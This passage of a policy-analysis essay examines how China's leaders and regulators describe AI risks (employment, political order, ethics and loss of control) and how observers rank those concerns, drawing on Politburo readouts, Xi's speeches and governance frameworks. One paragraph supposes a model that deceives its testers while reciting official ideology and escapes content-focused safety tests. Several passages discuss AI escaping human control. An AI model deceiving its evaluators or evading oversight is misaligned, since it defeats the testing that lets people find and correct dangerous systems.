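# How China's leaders talk about AI, jobs, social order and ethics, and how they rank these against loss of control

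## Who speaks for China's leadership on AI, and how their words are read

China's government has treated artificial intelligence as a national priority since July 2017, when the State Council, the country's cabinet, issued a plan for the technology, which appeared in English as DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). Since then, China's leaders have promoted AI as a source of growth and national strength while also talking about its dangers. They may worry that AI will destroy jobs or threaten political and social order, which in official usage means Communist Party rule and the absence of unrest. They also speak of ethical harms, and some of their language suggests a fear of losing control of AI, meaning that it would act beyond effective human oversight. Foreign observers disagree about which of these worries comes first for the leaders, and about whether any matters much to them compared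 with growth.

The evidence is mostly official text. The Politburo, the two dozen or so officials at the top of the Party, meets in private, and foreign access to archives and policymaking bodies has shrunk under Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary (Wang, 2025, *Political Discourse, Debate, and Decisionmaking in the Chinese Communist Party*). A sentence from Xi carries far more weight than one from a professor, even if both appear in the same newspaper in the same week. Alice Miller, a former CIA analyst of Chinese politics, suggested judging a text by its issuer's place in the hierarchy, according to The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017).

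### The order of authority

Xi, the most senior speaker, talks about AI in conference speeches and letters, which address foreigners as much as Chinese officials, and in Politburo study sessions, which address the Party. Under Xi the Politburo has held a study session roughly every six weeks, according to a translator's note to Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). One or more experts lecture on a single subject, the members discuss it, and Xi gives a speech that sets the Party line. Xinhua, the state news agency, then publishes a summary, or readout, which is usually the only public record. The scholar Yiyi Lu, quoted in DigiChina's *Translation* (2018), said the sessions serve, among other purposes, to send signals to lower officials, build consensus at the top and improve the leaders' image.

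The leadership's message on AI does reach lower officials. In May 2025, Beijing Institute of Technology (2025) sent its Party branches a study guide for all staff and students. The readout of the previous month's AI session was third on the compulsory reading list. The optional reading included an article on AI by Gao Wen, the computer scientist who had lectured the Politburo on the subject in 2018.

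Besides Xi's own words, the leadership speaks through documents that it approves as a body: the report to each five-yearly Party Congress, the communiqués of the Central Committee's plenums (its full meetings), and the five-year plans. Wang finds that Party leaders give these texts the greatest policymaking authority because agreeing on them takes so much work. The political scientist Holly Snape writes in *20th Party Congress Report Crash Course* that a Congress report takes about a year to draft. Wang cites an account in which leaders and research teams send in several thousand suggested changes, so the positions that remain are ones the Party's top leaders can accept.

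The 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, began in the same way, with recommendations that the Central Committee adopted at its Fourth Plenum in October 2025. A university faculty's study pack from that December, Beijing Institute of Technology's *2025年12月组织生活学习材料汇编* (2025), contains the communiqué and the recommendations, which are collective texts, along with Xi's own explanation of the recommendations. In a speech to provincial and ministerial leaders in January 2026, *在省部级主要领导干部学习贯彻党的二十届四中全会精神专题研讨班上的讲话*, Xi (2026) described making and carrying out five-year plans as an important political advantage of the Chinese system.

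It is unclear whether a speech by Xi outranks a plenum document. Officials now check that all the Party's rule-making documents agree with its authoritative determinations, which Wang says include Xi's speeches. But Snape stresses that a leader still has to turn his preferences into decisions that other leaders endorse. It seems safest to treat Xi's speeches as the earliest sign of where the Party line is going, and the collective documents as the record of what the leadership adopted. A worry that Xi voices once and that never reaches a plan therefore carries less weight than one that does.

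Government texts rank below the Party's. Each March the premier delivers the Government Work Report to the national legislature, reviewing the past year and setting tasks for the next one, so ministries have some reason to spend time on a risk the premier mentions there. State Council documents, like the 2017 AI plan, turn the Party's line into targets and assignments. They bind the bureaucracy, but the State Council has less room to set the line than it once had. According to CSIS, a Washington think tank, the 2018 restructuring of Party and state shifted significant authority from the State Council to the Party.

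Ministers' signed articles need more careful reading. When a ministry's Party committee signs an article and the *People's Daily*, the Central Committee's newspaper, prints it, the article represents the ministry's view. When an official signs alone, Wang treats the article as semi-authoritative, the view of an influential person and probably one of several circulating inside the Party. Wang's example is a 2015 article by Qu Qingshan on the timetable for Xi's "Chinese Dream". Qu ran the Party's history office and surely knew the subject, but he published under his own name in the *Beijing Daily*, a city paper, with no sign of central endorsement. An article like this by a minister on jobs or state security is good evidence of what the ministry wants, but weaker evidence of what Xi thinks.

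Regulators and standards bodies publish the most detailed lists of AI risks, but these lists don't necessarily represent the leadership's view. The best known is the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 of September 2025. A research paper by the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, presents it as showing how technical experts and policy advisers in China understand AI risks. A Carnegie commentary (2025) describes a drafting coalition of regulators, academics and companies, and suggests that the framework may serve as a technical reference and a foundation for later policy. Such a document is not itself policy, so the inclusion of a catastrophic risk shows only that experts close to the state have considered it and that nobody above them removed it.

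State media mostly relay the leadership's message. Within the *People's Daily*, editorials outrank commentator articles, which outrank ordinary ones, and Wang thinks the same order holds at other official outlets. On the day of Xi's July 2026 speech in Shanghai, Xinhua's *让人工智能不断增进全人类福祉、推动人类文明进步* (2026) repeated his four questions about living with AI word for word. Such an article shows which lines propaganda officials want people to remember, but adds no new information about what Xi believes. The *Global Times*, a nationalist tabloid that foreign journalists often quote, ranks lower still. According to The China Project, Miller considers nothing in it authoritative in any meaningful sense, because it is a commercial paper and does not represent its parent, the *People's Daily*.

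Scholars do not speak for the leadership, though some advise it. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University is an important outside adviser to the State Council, according to a Carnegie Endowment (2025) study of China's AI safety association. In August 2026 the *People's Daily* published *Leading Global AI Governance by Expanding the Supply of International Public Goods* (Xue and Chen, 2026) on its theory page, but it is still a signed article by two academics. Scholars can also stray far from what leaders have said. In *人工智能的民生伦理审视*, an essay on AI and people's livelihoods, Li (2021) quotes Xi on the first page and soon afterwards discusses superintelligent machines that might keep humans as pets, an idea that nothing in the quoted passage suggests.

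### Three founding statements

Most of what Chinese officials now say about AI risk goes back to a letter and two study sessions.

Xi wrote the letter for the opening of the first World AI Conference, in Shanghai on September 17, 2018. Li Qiang, then the city's Party secretary and now the premier, read it aloud to an audience that included foreign delegates, according to *President Xi Jinping sent a congratulatory letter* (2018), the account from the city's economic commission, SHEITC. Xi welcomed AI as new energy for the economy, then said it raises new questions in law, security, employment, ethics and government governance, according to the bilingual text in Xinhua's *习近平致信祝贺2018世界人工智能大会开幕* (2018). He did not name political and social order, though "security" or "governance" could include it, and the letter does not mention AI escaping human control. The Chinese list ends with *deng*,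 roughly "and so on", so Xi did not present it as complete.

Six weeks later, on October 31, the Politburo held its first study session on AI, where Gao Wen lectured. The readout is overwhelmingly about getting ahead. Xi called AI a "lead goose" technology, one that pulls others along, and wanted China to be among the leaders in research, with core technologies "firmly grasped in our own hands". Risk comes up near the end of a long paragraph on public services, where Xi asked for analysis and prevention of potential risks, protection of the people's interests and national security, and AI that is "secure, reliable, and controllable". He also asked for more research on legal, ethical and social issues.

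The readout mentions ethics again but no longer mentions employment by name. Xi spoke of AI creating more intelligent ways of working, not of anyone losing work. Social order comes up mainly as something AI can help with, since Xi wanted the technology deeply applied in public security and social governance. The readout mentions "autonomous operation" as one of AI's new characteristics without expressing alarm, and only the word "controllable" leaves room for concern about loss of control.

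The Politburo did not hold its second study session on AI until April 25, 2025. The official topic was the "development and supervision" of AI, and Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University gave the lecture. Xi said that AI brings unprecedented opportunities for development and also "unprecedented risks and challenges". "Unprecedented" translates two different Chinese phrases, as the side-by-side text in CSIS's *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* shows. The opportunities have never existed before (*qiansuo weiyou*), and the risks are ones nobody has encountered before (*qiansuo weiyu*). Xi then called for faster work on laws, policies, application rules and ethical norms, and for systems of technology monitoring, early warning and emergency response, so that AI would be safe, reliable and controllable. The Politburo had still held only two sessions on AI by May 2026,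 when Yu (2026), the head of a government research academy, reviewed them in *准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局*.

Xi did not say what the unprecedented risks were. He did not mention unemployment, and the only career support he mentioned was for AI talent. He did not name political or social order either. Again, he referred to loss of control only if that is what "controllable" means. Monitoring and emergency response would be sensible precautions against loss of control, but they would be equally sensible against cyberattacks or a flood of fake news.

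| Statement | Jobs | Political and social order | Ethics | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter, September 2018 | Named | Not named; "security" and "governance" might cover it | Named | Absent |
| Study session, October 2018 | Absent | "National security" named; AI appears as a tool of public security | Named | Not named; "controllable" might cover it |
| Study session, April 2025 | Absent | Absent by name | Named, as norms to be written | Not named; "controllable" might cover it |

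Between the 2018 and 2025 sessions, the discussion of risk grew from a couple of sentences at the end of a paragraph about something else to a paragraph of its own, one of the six that summarise Xi's 2025 speech. The other five cover, in order, China's progress and remaining gaps in AI, breakthroughs in research and core technology, industrial use, policy support (including talent), and international cooperation.

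### Safe from what, and controllable by whom

Much of the disagreement about these texts stems from how to translate *anquan*, which can mean either safety or security, as Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* notes. In English, safety means preventing harm in general, while security usually implies an adversary. The linguistic study *Security, Sicherheit, ānquán* (2024) treats the terms in its title as similar but different concepts, so neither English word is an exact translation of *anquan*.

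Translators have to choose between "security" and "safety", and their choices can make the wording seem to change when it hasn't. The 2018 and 2025 readouts use the same Chinese formula, but DigiChina's English version of the first has AI that is "secure, reliable, and controllable", while the English version of the second from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has "safety, reliability, and controllability". Someone comparing the two translations might wrongly conclude that the leadership had moved from a security mindset to a safety one.

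Regulators use the word just as broadly. One official standard for generative AI, translated by CSET, covers more than thirty *anquan* risks. The list includes algorithmic bias and leaks of personal data, as well as rules on how a chatbot should answer questions about China's political system. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) concludes that important parts of this official idea of safety are fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies. Even readers who reject that judgement can accept that a Chinese official who promises "AI safety" may have censorship in mind.

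"Controllable" (*kekong*) is ambiguous in a different way, because it doesn't specify who controls what. The April 2025 readout uses it in two senses within a few paragraphs. Xi first asked for a system of AI hardware and software that is "autonomously controllable" (*zizhu kekong*), by which he meant chips and basic software that foreigners cannot cut off. Later he asked for AI itself to be controllable.

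The sentence that officials repeat most is "Ensure that AI is safe, reliable and controllable." An engineer worried about runaway systems can read it as a demand that AI behave predictably and that people be able to stop it, while a state security officer can read it as a demand that AI keep secrets, do without foreign suppliers and stay under the direction of the authorities. Both are natural readings of the Chinese. In 2018 the words directly before it were about national security, which supports the officer's reading. In 2025 the words before it were about monitoring, warning and emergency response, which supports the engineer's reading more than the 2018 context did, but not decisively.

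Some analysts still treat the formula as evidence of what a writer thinks. The newsletter AI Safety in China took one essay's use of it to suggest concern about loss of control. That might be right, but the inference is weak, because by 2025 the formula was seven years old and a writer could have used it simply to follow the official line.

### Limits of the evidence

Wang describes a system of set phrases, *tifa*, which leaders issue and officials repeat verbatim to show loyalty, a practice called *biaotai*. When many officials call for safe, reliable and controllable AI, we therefore learn that Xi's phrase has authority, but very little about whether any of them fears AI. Counting words doesn't help much either. Analysts made much of the fact that "security" appeared 91 times in the 2022 Party Congress report, up from 54 in the previous one. Wang thinks this confuses frequency with importance,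 and cites a Party newspaper that complained of the same habit in 2012. It is more useful to look at where a phrase came from, which documents adopted it and whether its wording has changed.

Small changes in wording can reflect real decisions. In 2013 the Party changed its description of the market's role in allocating resources from "fundamental" to "decisive", and Party media later took care to credit Xi with the edit. Chinese commentators also read this way. Center for Strategic Translation's *How to Read a Party Congress Report* describes one who traces each slogan back to its first appearance and draws meaning from slight alterations. Miller has argued that the premises behind this long-standing practice of China-watching still hold, despite the many changes in Chinese media.

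One of the slogans that commentator traced, which calls on officials to "integrate development and security", makes it especially hard to rank the leaders' concerns. Wang notes that many *tifa* similarly pair two conflicting priorities and require the Party to plan for both. A leader who uses the phrase acknowledges the tension between growth and *anquan* without saying publicly which should take priority. Any argument over that choice happens in internal channels that outsiders cannot see.

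Readouts also omit much of what was said. Xinhua gives Xi's words in reported speech, names the lecturer but leaves out the lecture, and summarises the Politburo's discussion in a sentence. English versions from official media often contain even less, as DigiChina found in 2018. Fuller texts sometimes appear. The *People's Daily* printed Xi's July 2026 speech to an international audience in the first person the next day (People's Daily (2026)). Texts from closed meetings take longer. *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, took about four months to print what Xi told a study session on future industries in January 2026. That text, *前瞻布局和发展未来产业* (Xi (2026)), includes a warning about technology getting out of control. *Qiushi* took two months to publish an article from Xi's speech to the December 2025 economic conference, and Xinhua's announcement, *《求是》杂志发表习近平总书记重要文章《当前经济工作的重点任务》* (2026), shows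 that the article was only part of the speech. Even a full text is partly the work of anonymous drafters, whose work Zhao Shukai, an insider from the retired generation, describes in *Ghostwriters of Reform*.

All of this makes silence hard to interpret. Xi mentioned employment in the letter of September 2018, but it is missing from the readout six weeks later. He may have thought jobs were a suitable subject for an international conference but a distraction at a meeting about technology strategy. Or he may have raised the subject and Xinhua's editors left it out. The leaders may also have disagreed about it, or thought the problem was minor, far off or too sensitive to publicize. The China Project describes leaked censorship orders that restrict outlets to Xinhua's copy on sensitive subjects, so a topic can be scarce in the press because the authorities care about it a great deal. A single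 omission isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. Omissions are more informative when a subject is repeatedly missing from documents meant to list the Party's priorities, or when officials suddenly drop a phrase they had been repeating for years.

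## Four readings of what the leaders put first

Observers and Chinese officials read these texts in four ways. Some observers think political order comes before everything else for China's leaders. Others think losing control of AI has recently become one of the leaders' main fears, and a third group thinks growth outranks every risk. Chinese officials say development and security matter equally and need no ranking.

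Few analysts hold only one of these views. Sheehan and Singer (2025) give evidence for three of them in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*. They find that control of political content has driven China's binding AI rules, that experts close to the state now take loss of control seriously, and that Beijing still gives development more weight than risk.

Specialists were similarly divided in DigiChina's *Forum* on the Politburo's AI session of April 2025. DigiChina, a Stanford University project, asked eight of them to interpret the short readout, and they disagreed about whether Xi had mainly repeated his plans for growth or had given a new warning.

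### Political order first

On this reading, the leaders' main fear is that AI will weaken the Party's hold on power. They care about lost jobs or runaway systems mostly because either could cause unrest or undermine the Party's authority.

The best evidence is in the rules companies have to obey. The 2023 measures on generative AI, China's main regulation on the subject, require providers and users to uphold "core socialist values" and prevent content that incites subversion of state power, damages the national image or undermines social stability. Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* describes information control as a core design requirement of this system, because developers have to keep politically sensitive material out of their training data.

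The same measures determine which models get the closest scrutiny. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, explain that before releasing a model that could sway public opinion or mobilise society, providers must register it and pass a security assessment. A model's potential influence on the public therefore triggers the check, rather than its ability to help design a virus or deceive its developers.

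Under an official standard for these assessments, developers should write at least 2,000 test questions and update them at least monthly. China Media Project points out that the standard's list of risks begins with violations of core socialist values. Human Rights in China's *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026) cites research that found more and more political requirements in China's technical standards for generative AI.

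Supporters of this reading can also point to who regulates AI. Zhuang Rongwen has led the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the lead regulator of generative AI, since 2018, and is also a deputy head of the Party's Propaganda Department. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that his dual role ties AI regulation directly to the system of information control. By contrast, China has no agency that both specialises in the risks of the most advanced models and has authority over all the ministries concerned.

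Alvin Graylin, a fellow at the Asia Society, attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), he reports that contacts close to the regulators told him "safety" in practice meant security and information control. He concluded that the authorities focused much more on politically sensitive content than on catastrophic misuse or AI moving beyond human control, and he expected proposals for cooperation on loss of control to make little progress. His evidence is second-hand and his contacts are anonymous, but they had less reason than a minister to repeat the official line.

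Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) reach a related conclusion from policy documents. In *The Stories We Govern By*, they write that Chinese policy has not adopted the Western framing of AI as a speculative threat to human existence, and that it treats AI as a tool for social stability and economic modernisation. But their paper is mostly about three Western manifestos and gives China only a paragraph. Their finding also fits the growth-first reading about as well, because a government that sees AI as a tool for stability need not see it as a threat to stability.

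The order-first reading is compatible with the leaders' interest in jobs and growth. Transformer's *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire* argues that if jobs for graduates disappear, the authorities will face a new threat to economic and social stability. Jamestown Foundation (2025) describes the spread of AI through the economy as a way to sustain the Party's political legitimacy. If that is right, the leaders want growth because it helps keep them in power.

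None of the eight contributors to the April 2025 forum put political security first, perhaps because the readout doesn't mention it by name, though Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, which works on AI safety in China, observed that existing regulations focus mainly on political content, privacy and bias. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China came closer in DigiChina's *Forum* on Xi's July 2026 speech, where she expected China to compete vigorously in AI while keeping development and stability ahead of short-term gains.

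This reading has two problems. The first is that much of the evidence comes from the CAC, a regulator whose job is to police content, and its rules would be full of censorship whatever Xi feared most. The same caution applies to the article on AI's political dangers by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security. The second is that almost any risk can be described as a risk to stability, so the reading could fit any evidence.

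If this reading is right, leaders speaking to Party officials about AI will raise ideology and public opinion before other dangers, and they will explain their concern about jobs or runaway systems by the effect on stability. When speaking to foreigners, they will talk about sovereignty instead. An initiative on AI agents that the CAC published in July 2026 fits this last prediction, since it has a section on "respecting diverse governance models", as Johanna Costigan noted in DigiChina's second forum. The reading would be less plausible if Party documents repeatedly treated loss of control as a danger to people in general, or if leaders relaxed political controls so that Chinese companies could build better models.

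### Loss of control among the top concerns

The analysts who take this view say that a worry about runaway AI, once confined to scientists, has reached China's top leaders. They don't say that the leaders fear it more than anything else.

Their main document is the CAC-guided Framework 2.0 of September 2025. A new appendix on trustworthy AI begins with human control and says people should keep final decision-making authority. The framework also proposes circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. Sheehan and Singer quote Hong Yanqing, a professor at Beijing Institute of Technology, who thought the new version brought existential risks, such as AI evolving behaviour that nobody can control, into policy considerations.

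The framework isn't binding and the leadership didn't write it, so these analysts need some reason to think that the concern has reached the leadership. They can point to texts from increasingly senior bodies. In 2021 an expert committee of the science ministry called for AI to remain under human control, though the Carnegie Endowment cautions that this was soft law and did not necessarily represent the leadership's view. In July 2024 the Central Committee's Third Plenum called for oversight systems to ensure the safety of AI. It placed AI safety alongside biological security and natural disasters, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* review of that year. *AI Policy in China* reports that the official study materials on the plenum's decision, which Xi co-edited, ask for forward-looking prevention.

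Zhang and colleagues also cite the National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025, which lists AI security incidents next to earthquakes and infectious diseases. They infer that the authorities are seriously considering AI catastrophes, meaning events that cause at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage. The listing seems weak evidence for this, since the same list includes network data security. Zhang and colleagues also concede that current rules mainly address content and ordinary security harms.

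Two contributions to the April 2025 forum support this reading. Scott Singer called the phrase "unprecedented risks and challenges" Xi's most direct acknowledgement of AI safety concerns so far. He also noted that Xi had described AI as a "global public good", a term that Chinese and foreign scientists had used in a statement on AI safety issued in Venice in 2024. Singer took this as a sign that China's safety-minded experts were gaining influence, though he said they remained a minority. He repeated the suggestion two months later in a Carnegie Endowment study that he co-wrote, so the study is not independent support.

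Wagner and Zhou were more cautious. They thought it plausible but unconfirmed that the Politburo had discussed the risks of the most advanced systems. They thought Xi had amplified existing policy without changing its direction.

Helen Toner of Georgetown University drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same readout. She was struck by how little the message had changed since 2018. The readout didn't mention large language models, agents or artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. She also described the lecturer the Politburo had chosen, Zheng Nanning, as an old-school computer vision researcher. But three months later Zheng publicly warned that AI could escape control by repeatedly improving itself, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the 2025 World AI Conference. It's unclear whether he gave the Politburo the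 same warning, but his background is no longer good evidence that he didn't.

Toner's point about silence was stronger in 2025 than it is now. In July 2026 Xi told the World AI Conference that governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". MIRI, an American research institute that campaigns against building superintelligence, puts this line first among the Chinese statements collected in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies wrote in DigiChina's second forum that the speech contained Xi's first known reference to loss of control specifically in AI. She did not think it proved that he shared the worries of international safety researchers.

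Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group offered an explanation for the timing. While Chinese models lagged, officials saw the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem, and leaders tended to leave safety to the end of their remarks. Now that the models are close to the frontier, she thinks Beijing has more reason to take the problem seriously. It also has more reason to appear to, and Lu did not say which motive was at work.

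Concordia AI has continued to report movement in this direction. A September 2026 briefing covers the AI regulator's warnings about loss of control and AI-related biological risks, and another covers version 3.0 of the governance framework, which came out the same month. Concordia AI also takes part in these debates, having co-written a risk framework for advanced AI with the Shanghai AI Laboratory in 2025. MIRI and Zhang's group also want stronger safety policy. All three may be right, but people who search official texts for encouraging signs are likely to find some.

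If loss of control has become a top concern, Xi and his colleagues should mention it to Chinese officials as well as to foreign guests. As AI improves, they should become more specific, distinguishing systems that act against their operators' wishes from technology that causes trouble in other ways, and they should eventually put somebody in charge of the problem. This reading would look much weaker if the phrase appeared only in conference speeches and technical guidance, and not in the Party's own plans and work assignments.

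### Growth first

Shujing He, an analyst at the consultancy Plenum, clearly stated the growth-first view in March 2026, after the national legislature opened its annual session. She said "advancing AI adoption and capability" appeared to be a higher priority than dealing with job displacement in advance, according to a Reuters report in Gulf Today.

He's claim was narrower than the reading it supports. She said "for now" and compared adoption only with job losses, not with political order or loss of control. She also thought the government's upbeat language left it room to respond if the labour market got worse.

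The economic motive is clear. China had just set a growth target of 4.5% to 5%, its lowest since the 1990s. About 300 million people will retire over the next decade, and the government hopes AI will raise productivity enough to compensate. The same report quotes two economists who doubt that this will go smoothly. Alicia Garcia-Herrero of the bank Natixis expects lower wages and more youth unemployment, and the labour economist Cai Fang has written that job destruction often comes before job creation and outweighs it. These doubts don't count against the growth-first reading, because leaders can put growth first even if they misjudge its consequences.

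Three of the forum's eight contributors leaned this way in April 2025, though for different reasons. Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, thought Xi's main goal was to get AI used throughout the economy. In her view, China believes it can win its competition with the United States through adoption, without racing to AGI. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society saw much more of a race. He thought the leaders regarded falling behind as an existential threat, especially when Washington was trying to restrict their access to chips, which would make losing to America the catastrophe that worries them most.

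Kevin Neville, a writer and researcher, also emphasised the drive to build domestic capacity, which he saw as China's version of what many governments were doing in response to economic volatility and shifting geopolitical alignments. Toner fits this reading only in part. She noted that the readout reaffirmed AI as a high priority and left out the newest risks, but warned that it gave only a brief glimpse of the Party's thinking.

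These analysts disagree about what the leaders want AI for. Loke played down AGI, while the Jamestown Foundation article from six months later calls it a top-priority project that would, if it succeeded, close the gap with American companies. Some of the disagreement may be over what AGI means. Graylin found that Chinese laboratories define it as AI that is "smart enough to do human work". Someone interested in AI adoption could share that goal, and achieving it would make job displacement very hard to avoid.

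The political rules on generative AI are a serious problem for the view that China's leaders put growth ahead of every risk. Developers told Graylin that they already find the government's constraints burdensome, but the government keeps those constraints. The leaders may care more about growth than about protecting jobs or preventing loss of control, but they don't seem willing to give up censorship for it.

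Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are a better example for the growth-first side. Framework 2.0 says that they make it easier for criminals to train malicious models. Xi still reaffirmed China's support for open source in July 2026, and Schaefer's explanation was that it could make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. That same month, Chinese officials were reportedly considering limits on foreign access to the most advanced models. But Arcesati couldn't tell whether they were worried about dangerous systems or about valuable know-how leaking out, and a government that puts growth first would have good reason to prevent leaks.

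If growth does come first, leaders will set targets and deadlines for using AI while describing its risks briefly and in general terms. With the Chinese public, they will discuss job losses in terms of retraining and new kinds of work. They will tell foreign audiences about shared benefits and Chinese technology that other countries can use. The best evidence against this reading would be a decision to sacrifice some growth, such as holding back a useful model because testers had found it hard to control, or slowing automation in an industry to protect its workers.

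### Development and security together

Chinese officials reject the question of what comes first, saying that the country needs both development and security and that good policy serves both at once. Premier Li Qiang said at the 2025 World AI Conference that development must be weighed against security risks (Bailey and Lin, 2025, *China urges global consensus on balancing AI development, security*). At Davos that January, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang said he hoped good rules would make AI an "Ali Baba's treasure cave" and not a "Pandora's Box".

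The slogan has a respectable argument behind it. An AI accident could turn the public against the technology, which would hurt growth. A China that fell behind in AI would be less secure because it would depend on foreign suppliers. If both are true, a leader who asks for more growth and more security isn't necessarily evading a choice. Sheehan and Singer write that Chinese policymakers hope technical standards and model testing, which they can revise quickly, will provide guardrails without burdensome new laws. If safety measures impose little burden, leaders have much less need to rank safety against growth.

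Costigan's contribution to the April 2025 forum is the closest to the official account. She disagreed with people who assume that the Party would stop short of AGI because it would never allow an uncontrollable superhuman intelligence. To her, policymakers seemed to tacitly support AGI as long as it was economically useful and had basic safety mechanisms. She expected Beijing to promote the technology while looking for new ways to govern it. Trivium's newsletter, in *Regulating open source* (2026), likewise described Xi's July speech as "balancing development and security", though it also said he had ranked stability ahead of near-term gains.

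Xi's own ordering of that speech seems to favor development slightly over risk. The first of his four points was about openness and innovation-driven development, according to the summary from China's State Council (2026). The second, about risk, includes a demand that AI always remain under human control, but in the next sentence of the official English text from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Xi opposes countries that overstretch the idea of national security. That sounds like a complaint about American restrictions on technology, so even the part of the speech about security contains an argument for keeping markets open to China.

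State media pair development with security so freely that the pairing can lose its meaning. In August 2026, the Global Times article *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* quoted the head of a company that had just launched a "Robot Phone" as saying that China has excellent conditions for bringing AI into products. The article then attributed this confidence to institutions that coordinate development and security. Scholars repeat the idea more soberly. A publication from CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University, says that Beijing has repeatedly stressed the importance of balancing innovation and safety.

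If the official account is right that growth and security carry equal weight, leaders should pair them before every audience and give both specific tasks, budgets and responsible agencies. When the two conflict, leaders should sometimes favour growth and sometimes security. This would be better evidence than repetition of a set phrase, which can't confirm the account. The account would fail if growth always came with numerical targets and security only with general instructions, or if leaders kept settling conflicts in favour of the same side.

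### Where the readings conflict

One dispute is whether leaders see job loss as a danger or an adjustment. The first version of the governance framework referred vaguely to changing "traditional views on employment". Framework 2.0 says outright that AI is causing a significant decline in demand for traditional labour, and treats this as a risk. But Wei Sun, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, told Reuters in March 2026 that China is publicly emphasising retraining and talent development. Leaders who see an adjustment will help workers move into new jobs, while those who see a danger will probably also try to slow the losses or compensate people who lose out, and may connect unemployment with unrest.

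The readings also conflict over whose security the leaders have in mind. Sheehan and Singer suggest that the Party fears AI escaping "human—and therefore the party's—control". The distinction between human and Party control may not matter much for a runaway system, but it matters a great deal for the systems that regulators test today. A chatbot that obeys its operator but criticises one-party rule is a problem for the Party and hardly a threat to humanity. A model that recites official ideology perfectly while deceiving its testers is more a threat to humanity than a problem for the Party, and a bank of 2,000 questions about forbidden content would probably miss it.

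Arcesati points to an essay that the Party's main theory journal published the day before Xi's speech. On her reading, it defined human control broadly enough to include preserving people's judgement and power in an age of AI. This concern for humanity differs from the fear of superintelligence that dominates Western debates about safety.

The last dispute is about whether talk of losing control is meant for people at home or abroad. Many of the official statements in MIRI's collection were made at places like Davos and the United Nations, or at a meeting with an American president. Lu gives a reason to discount such statements. More than 200 prominent researchers and former heads of state had called for binding limits on AI, and Chinese leaders have an incentive to show such people that they share these concerns.

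But among foreign audiences, China is most actively courting governments in developing countries. Talk of runaway AI seems unlikely to win them over, because safety may not be what they most want to hear about. At the first UN dialogue on AI governance in July 2026, most non-government groups ranked safety first, while governments gave priority to building capacity, according to Graylin and colleagues.

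There is some evidence of a domestic audience too. Sheehan and Singer think Framework 2.0 is mainly for Chinese regulators and companies, even though it came with an official English translation. The CAC released it during a domestic cybersecurity week rather than at the UN meetings a week later, and the first version had quickly led to Chinese technical standards. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #25* reported that state media also mentioned AI and loss of control after a leadership study session in January 2026.

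Xi told China's scientists on July 8, nine days before his speech in Shanghai, that AI was an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword". Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) interpreted this as a shift from saying that AI might go wrong to saying that it was going wrong. The warning is hard to dismiss as diplomacy because Xi was addressing a domestic audience, but "double-edged sword" could refer to unemployment, cyberattacks or political trouble just as easily as to AI that nobody can stop.

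## What leaders say about AI and jobs

Xi Jinping raised employment in his 2018 letter on AI, but job losses do not appear in either readout of the Politburo's AI sessions. The subject returned in the Party's documents on employment, whose wording has changed several times since 2024. These changes give some idea of whether the leaders see job losses as a danger or as an adjustment that workers can make with help.

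### The first mentions, in 2024 and 2025

On May 27, 2024, the Politburo held a study session on employment, with a lecture by Mo Rong, the head of the Chinese Academy of Labor and Social Security. Xi tied employment to the country's "long-term stability", according to Xinhua's English readout, *Xi urges promotion of high-quality and sufficient employment* (2024). The Chinese phrase, *changzhi jiu'an*, means lasting order and peace, so Xi was making a political point as well as an economic one. The readout describes new technology as a source of new industries and as something training has to keep up with, but not as a threat to jobs.

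In November the Party journal *Qiushi* printed the main parts of the speech, including a passage on employment trends that the readout had left out. In the official English version, *Advancing High-Quality and Full Employment*, Xi (2025) named four trends that were having a growing effect on employment: falling birthrates, an ageing population, regional differences in population change, and the "digital transformation of the economy". He seemed mildly worried about these trends but didn't mention AI.

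Xi thought the main problem was a mismatch between the workers China has and the workers its employers want. If he is right, a clerk who loses work to software needs a new skill and some help finding one of the existing vacancies. His diagnosis fits much less well if AI reduces the total amount of work employers want people to do. Xi also asked officials to assess how major policies and projects affect employment, and to build an "employment-friendly development model". Both requests reappear in the AI guidelines of October 2026, and the second is in their title.

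AI first appeared by name in the employment documents in September 2024, when the Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued opinions on high-quality and full employment. Officials were to "proactively respond to the impact" on jobs of fast-developing technologies such as AI, according to Zhou (2024), in *Steps taken for evolving job market*. The official English summary, Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote high-quality, sufficient employment* (2024), doesn't mention AI, and mentions the digital economy only as a source of new jobs.

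The regulatory news service MLex covered the same document under the headline *China warns of AI's impact on jobs as economic challenges persist*. "Warns" is a little strong, because *yingxiang*, the Chinese word translated as "impact", can equally mean a good influence. But the document told officials to respond proactively, which suggests concern about harm. That instruction carried the authority of the Central Committee, so from then on officials were under orders from the Party as a body to deal with AI's effect on jobs.

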